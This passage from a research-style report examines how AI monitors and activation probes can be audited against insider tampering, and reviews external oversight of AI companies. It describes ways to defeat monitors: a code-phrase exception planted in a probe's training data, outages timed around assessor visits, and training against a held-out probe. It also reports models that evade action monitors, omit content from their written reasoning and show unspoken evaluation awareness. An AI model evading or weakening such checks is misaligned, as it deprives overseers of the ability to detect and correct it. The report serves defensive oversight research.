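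One combination, Gemma with float16, failed completely because Gemma's activations grew too large for the format and most of the stored values became invalid. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, an invalid number never counts as above a threshold, so a monitor that flags scores above τ would flag nothing. A developer should make the monitor treat an invalid score as an alarm.

Khatri's figures are only a starting point for a deception probe. Spam and film reviews are easy to classify, and Khatri warns that safety probes, which apply strict thresholds to harder cases, are probably more sensitive to rounding. Production servers also use larger batches and often several processors. An auditor should therefore measure how much each probe's output normally varies on trusted machines, and set the tolerance before examining the developer's log.

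Any tolerance for numerical differences lets a dishonest operator blame some discrepancies on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) aims to prevent this with software that imitates every rounding decision of a graphics processor. The software predicted the exact outputs of language models on four types of Nvidia hardware. Rounding errors then become evidence of which hardware and software the operator used. The software runs on an ordinary processor, so it is probably best suited to small samples.

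### Canary tests

Re-running shows whether the logged scores are correct, but it doesn't show whether alerts reach anyone. Canary tests can check this if each planted case goes through the whole system, from the request to the reviewer. They can expose a disconnected alarm or a filter that gives everything a low priority, even if the files that the auditors hash are unchanged.

Suppose that a working monitor catches every canary and that tampering makes it miss a share q of them. The chance that n independent canaries reveal the tampering is

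1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 5%, 60 canaries reveal the tampering with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If q is 1%, reaching the same probability takes about 300 canaries. A developer that sends 60 a day would probably discover the 5% fault within a day.

The developer needs more canaries if the monitor misses some even when it is working properly. To notice a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% with the same 95% probability, the developer needs about 290 canaries, even if it accepts a false alarm in one test out of twenty. Canaries that a working monitor reliably catches are therefore a better choice. They can show that the monitor has stopped working, but not how well it detects difficult cases.

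Canaries also have to be independent. Sixty versions of the same prompt may all pass or fail together, so they provide little more information than one. Canaries should vary in wording and topic, and come from accounts that resemble those of ordinary users. In *VeriLLM*, the computers doing the work can't tell test requests from real ones, so their owners can't behave well only during tests. Whoever plants the canaries could publish a salted commitment to each day's list beforehand. Nobody could then dismiss a missed alert by claiming that the prompt wasn't a canary, or add an easy case to the list after seeing the results.

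A change aimed at one narrow trigger can pass every canary. If an insider makes the monitor ignore requests that contain a particular code phrase, and no canary contains it, then q is zero and no number of canaries would detect the change. The other checks may still catch it. Adding the exception to a committed file changes the file's hash, and adding it elsewhere in the pipeline produces a false score that an auditor could find by re-running that request. But if the insider built the exception into the probe's training data before the developer committed to the probe, the hash will match and the re-run will reproduce the same harmless score. Finding the exception then requires examining the training data or using a separately built detector that doesn't share it.

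## What outside reviewers have observed inside AI companies

Logs, canary tests and separately built detectors protect a monitor only if a company uses them. Outsiders learn what companies do by interviewing staff, testing models before release, reviewing safety reports, or working inside the companies for weeks or months. Most of what they have reported is about monitors that read text, such as an agent's actions or written reasoning, and very little is about activation probes.

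### What experts told the UK government

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, published *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based the report on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, along with a literature review and their own analysis. Interviews can reveal practices that companies have never published, but they are not inspections of the systems the experts described. Some experts preferred to stay anonymous, so readers can't tell exactly whose experience the report reflects.

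The report covers both text monitors and white-box methods, such as probes, which examine a model's internals. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Taylor (2026) calls white-box methods "a promising backstop", but not yet mature enough to compensate if other kinds of oversight get worse. Developers are starting to use linear probes in some production systems, while more advanced techniques remain experimental. The summary's example of production use is Gemini, where Google uses probes to look for misuse by customers. This example is little evidence of whether companies use probes to look for secret loyalties.

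UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* states that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's models but depend on features that may not last, including internal representations that people can interpret. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Some of this decline could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features involved. The experts disagreed about how far models will use concepts that people don't share. This matters for probes because a developer has to recognize a concept before labeling examples of it.

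Taylor adds, as a personal observation, that bad behavior is usually much harder to catch when the model is unaware of it, as with an isolated backdoor. This fits the experiment with the fictional cloud provider, in which a lie probe worked only while the condition for the hidden goal was active.

### AISI's tests before release

AISI followed the interviews with its own measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests of frontier models to track the features that make agents easy to monitor. They found that many of these features are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The monitors they consider are language models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

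The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning has less to examine when the model can solve such problems without writing anything down.

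Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use. In a simulated test with a monitor that read only actions, recent models went undetected more often than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

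OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They note that monitoring can use actions or activations, and that OpenAI has so far also relied on written reasoning.

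These results strengthen the case for monitoring activations, since a model that doesn't write out its reasoning still has to compute it. But they aren't evidence that probes could make up for the missing text, because a probe that detects deception in a model that writes out its plans may miss it in one that doesn't.

### A probe in Anthropic's own testing

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the most specific account of a company using probes to study a model's hidden behavior. It describes how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. The model's written output mentioned being tested 0.8% of the time. Anthropic found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time using probes built from contrasting sets of prompts, along with a tool that translates activations into words.

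Nobody has independent labels for what a model noticed but didn't mention, so the 6.5% may include false positives. Another experiment makes it more likely that the signal was real. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and an earlier model, some kinds of misaligned behavior increased. Suppressing irrelevant representations would probably have changed behavior less.

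Anthropic ran these tests itself on its own model, and nobody was trying to weaken the probes. The tests show that a developer can learn something from a model's activations that its text doesn't reveal, but they don't show that the method would still work if a disloyal employee tried to undermine it.

A company's rules about its probes matter as much as the probes' accuracy. AISI's summary of its May report, Apollo's account of the Mythos tests and the published terms of outside assessments at OpenAI don't state who may read a probe's weights or whether companies keep their deception probes out of training. Companies may still have such rules, and a company with a secret probe would have some reason not to publish them. But outsiders can't currently assume that any deployed probe is secret or has been kept out of training.

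### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of July 15, and argued in one section that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

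This conclusion depends little on monitoring. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much harm, the argument will weaken as they become more capable, even if the monitors stay the same. METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR judged Anthropic's monitoring as a whole, not activation probes in particular.

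In May, METR (2026) published a review with a similar outcome. It agreed with Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but relied partly on other evidence because it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The report had drawn on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. Such errors are easy to miss without the underlying data, and a summary of a probe's test results could contain similar ones.

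Anthropic's August report also contains unflattering disclosures. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* include one on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and another on exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from grading during training. Even a perfect probe would not have helped in the first case, because nobody had connected a monitor to those agents. The second is the kind of leak between monitoring and training that can make a held-out monitor unreliable.

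*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument assumed that AI systems inside the company would get oversight at least as strong as human employees do. The reviewers objected that the company had described this oversight only abstractly and hadn't demonstrated it. They also warned of circularity if AI systems help write the monitors and logging systems that later watch AI systems. The reviewers assessed the argument on paper, so they couldn't say how well Google's monitors work in practice.

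METR has also tested monitoring systems directly. In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several. METR (2026) thought none of them severely undermined the main claims in an earlier Anthropic report. METR separately examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in October that it had gaps in coverage and resilience. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This closes a gap in coverage but doesn't by itself make the monitors harder to defeat.

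### New terms of access

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. An evaluator who could only send questions to the finished model would not see an insider's changes to a monitor.

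In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. It can, however, require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators are meant to see that material and publish their conclusions instead.

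OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has a defined task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the work. Apollo Research and Transluce give their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

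| Assessor | Task and access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments; six staff with employee-like access | Publishes its results; no company veto | Anthropic can require some; METR can disclose their effect |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a further test of monitors agreed in outline | Publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
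| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Two reports; information from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | A report on released models only | Non-public information; a board committee gets the full version |
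| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Lessons as the work progresses | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Goodfire's task is the only one of these centered on activations. Apollo will ask whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable, and Transluce will read models' raw chains of thought. METR will have the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for the training run it examines. Those three assessments may reveal a good deal about text monitors without examining any deception probes OpenAI has.

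Critics consider OpenAI's arrangements too narrow. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved.

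OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The restriction on conversations is a serious problem for insider risk, because a junior engineer who has noticed a colleague quietly raising a probe's threshold is unlikely to tell an outsider if the company has to know about the conversation first.

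### Could an assessor hold a secret probe?

An outside group could test the company's secret probe and report the results, or it could keep its own probe that nobody at the company can see or change. Current arrangements are much better suited to testing the company's probe than to keeping a separate one.

An assessor who tests a probe needs access to activations and permission to publish the result. Apollo Research has argued that evaluators should have the same kinds of access as a company's own testers, and should get activations by default when they have reason to suspect hidden evaluation awareness. OpenAI's description of Apollo's access, as Mowshowitz quotes it, includes training checkpoints, monitoring systems and flagged behavior, but doesn't mention activations. Checkpoint access could mean permission to read the model's internals or only to generate text with it.

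An assessor can still report usefully on a secret probe when some evidence is redacted. The probe's weights and training data have to stay out of any public report anyway, so the assessor needs to publish only a few facts, such as the probe's recall on cases the company hadn't seen. One recent assessment suggests that a company might allow this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the speed of AI research and not monitoring, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

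The drawback is that readers have to trust the assessor's judgment. They can see that METR reached a conclusion and that important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Reviews done inside companies don't always have this drawback. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

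Keeping a separate probe would be harder. Anthropic supplies the METR team's equipment, so an administrator might be able to read a probe stored on it. A probe also needs refitting when the model changes, so its keeper has to stay for years rather than the six weeks of Transluce's pilot. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, so an executive might be able to weaken an outside probe by delaying the next request for activations.

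Goodfire has the most relevant skills for this job, but its role at OpenAI conflicts with the job because its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve training. That may well make the models safer, but a probe is no longer held out once its findings reach the people who train the model. If OpenAI also wanted Goodfire to maintain a final check, Goodfire would have to assign different people to it and keep their results away from the training team.

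OpenAI's general principles for assessors include time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for an ordinary security flaw, because publishing it early could help attackers. But if a held-out probe has flagged a new model, the company could use the time to train against the probe. The assessor would need to hold back some detectors and test cases for a second check.

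Transluce's terms include two useful protections against senior insiders. It will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns to that committee directly. An executive could therefore remove an embarrassing detail from the public report, but the committee would still see it. The terms don't let Transluce stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

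### What a visit can miss

Companies largely decide what outsiders see. METR's March test covered only a subset of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and Apollo will get selected models and relevant training data. Even if everyone selects honestly, the material will tend to come from teams that keep good records. A dishonest insider who helps prepare the material could leave out a crucial probe or training run. Assessors can reduce this risk by choosing from a complete list of models and monitors, but they then need a way to confirm that the list is complete.

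The visits are also short. Suppose an insider switches off a probe for one randomly chosen week of the year. A three-week visit has about an 8% chance of overlapping with that week, a six-week visit about 13%, and a four-month visit about 35%. An insider who knows the dates could avoid any overlap by waiting until the assessors leave. Reliable logs would let assessors check the months they weren't there, and unannounced visits would make it harder for an insider to time the outage.

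The system may have changed by the time a review appears. METR published its October review more than three months after the date Anthropic's risk report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models in the meantime. The fixes companies make after a review can also introduce new faults, which nobody outside the company will find until the next review.

None of these reviews tested whether activation monitors hold up against insiders who know their design. METR's researchers acted as a misbehaving AI agent facing monitors of internal agents, and AISI measured how models behave under monitors that read text. No one is publicly known to have tested a deployed activation probe against an insider, whether a person or an AI agent. Such a test would have to give a trusted employee realistic knowledge and permissions, let them try to weaken the probe or its alerts, and count how often colleagues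 noticed.
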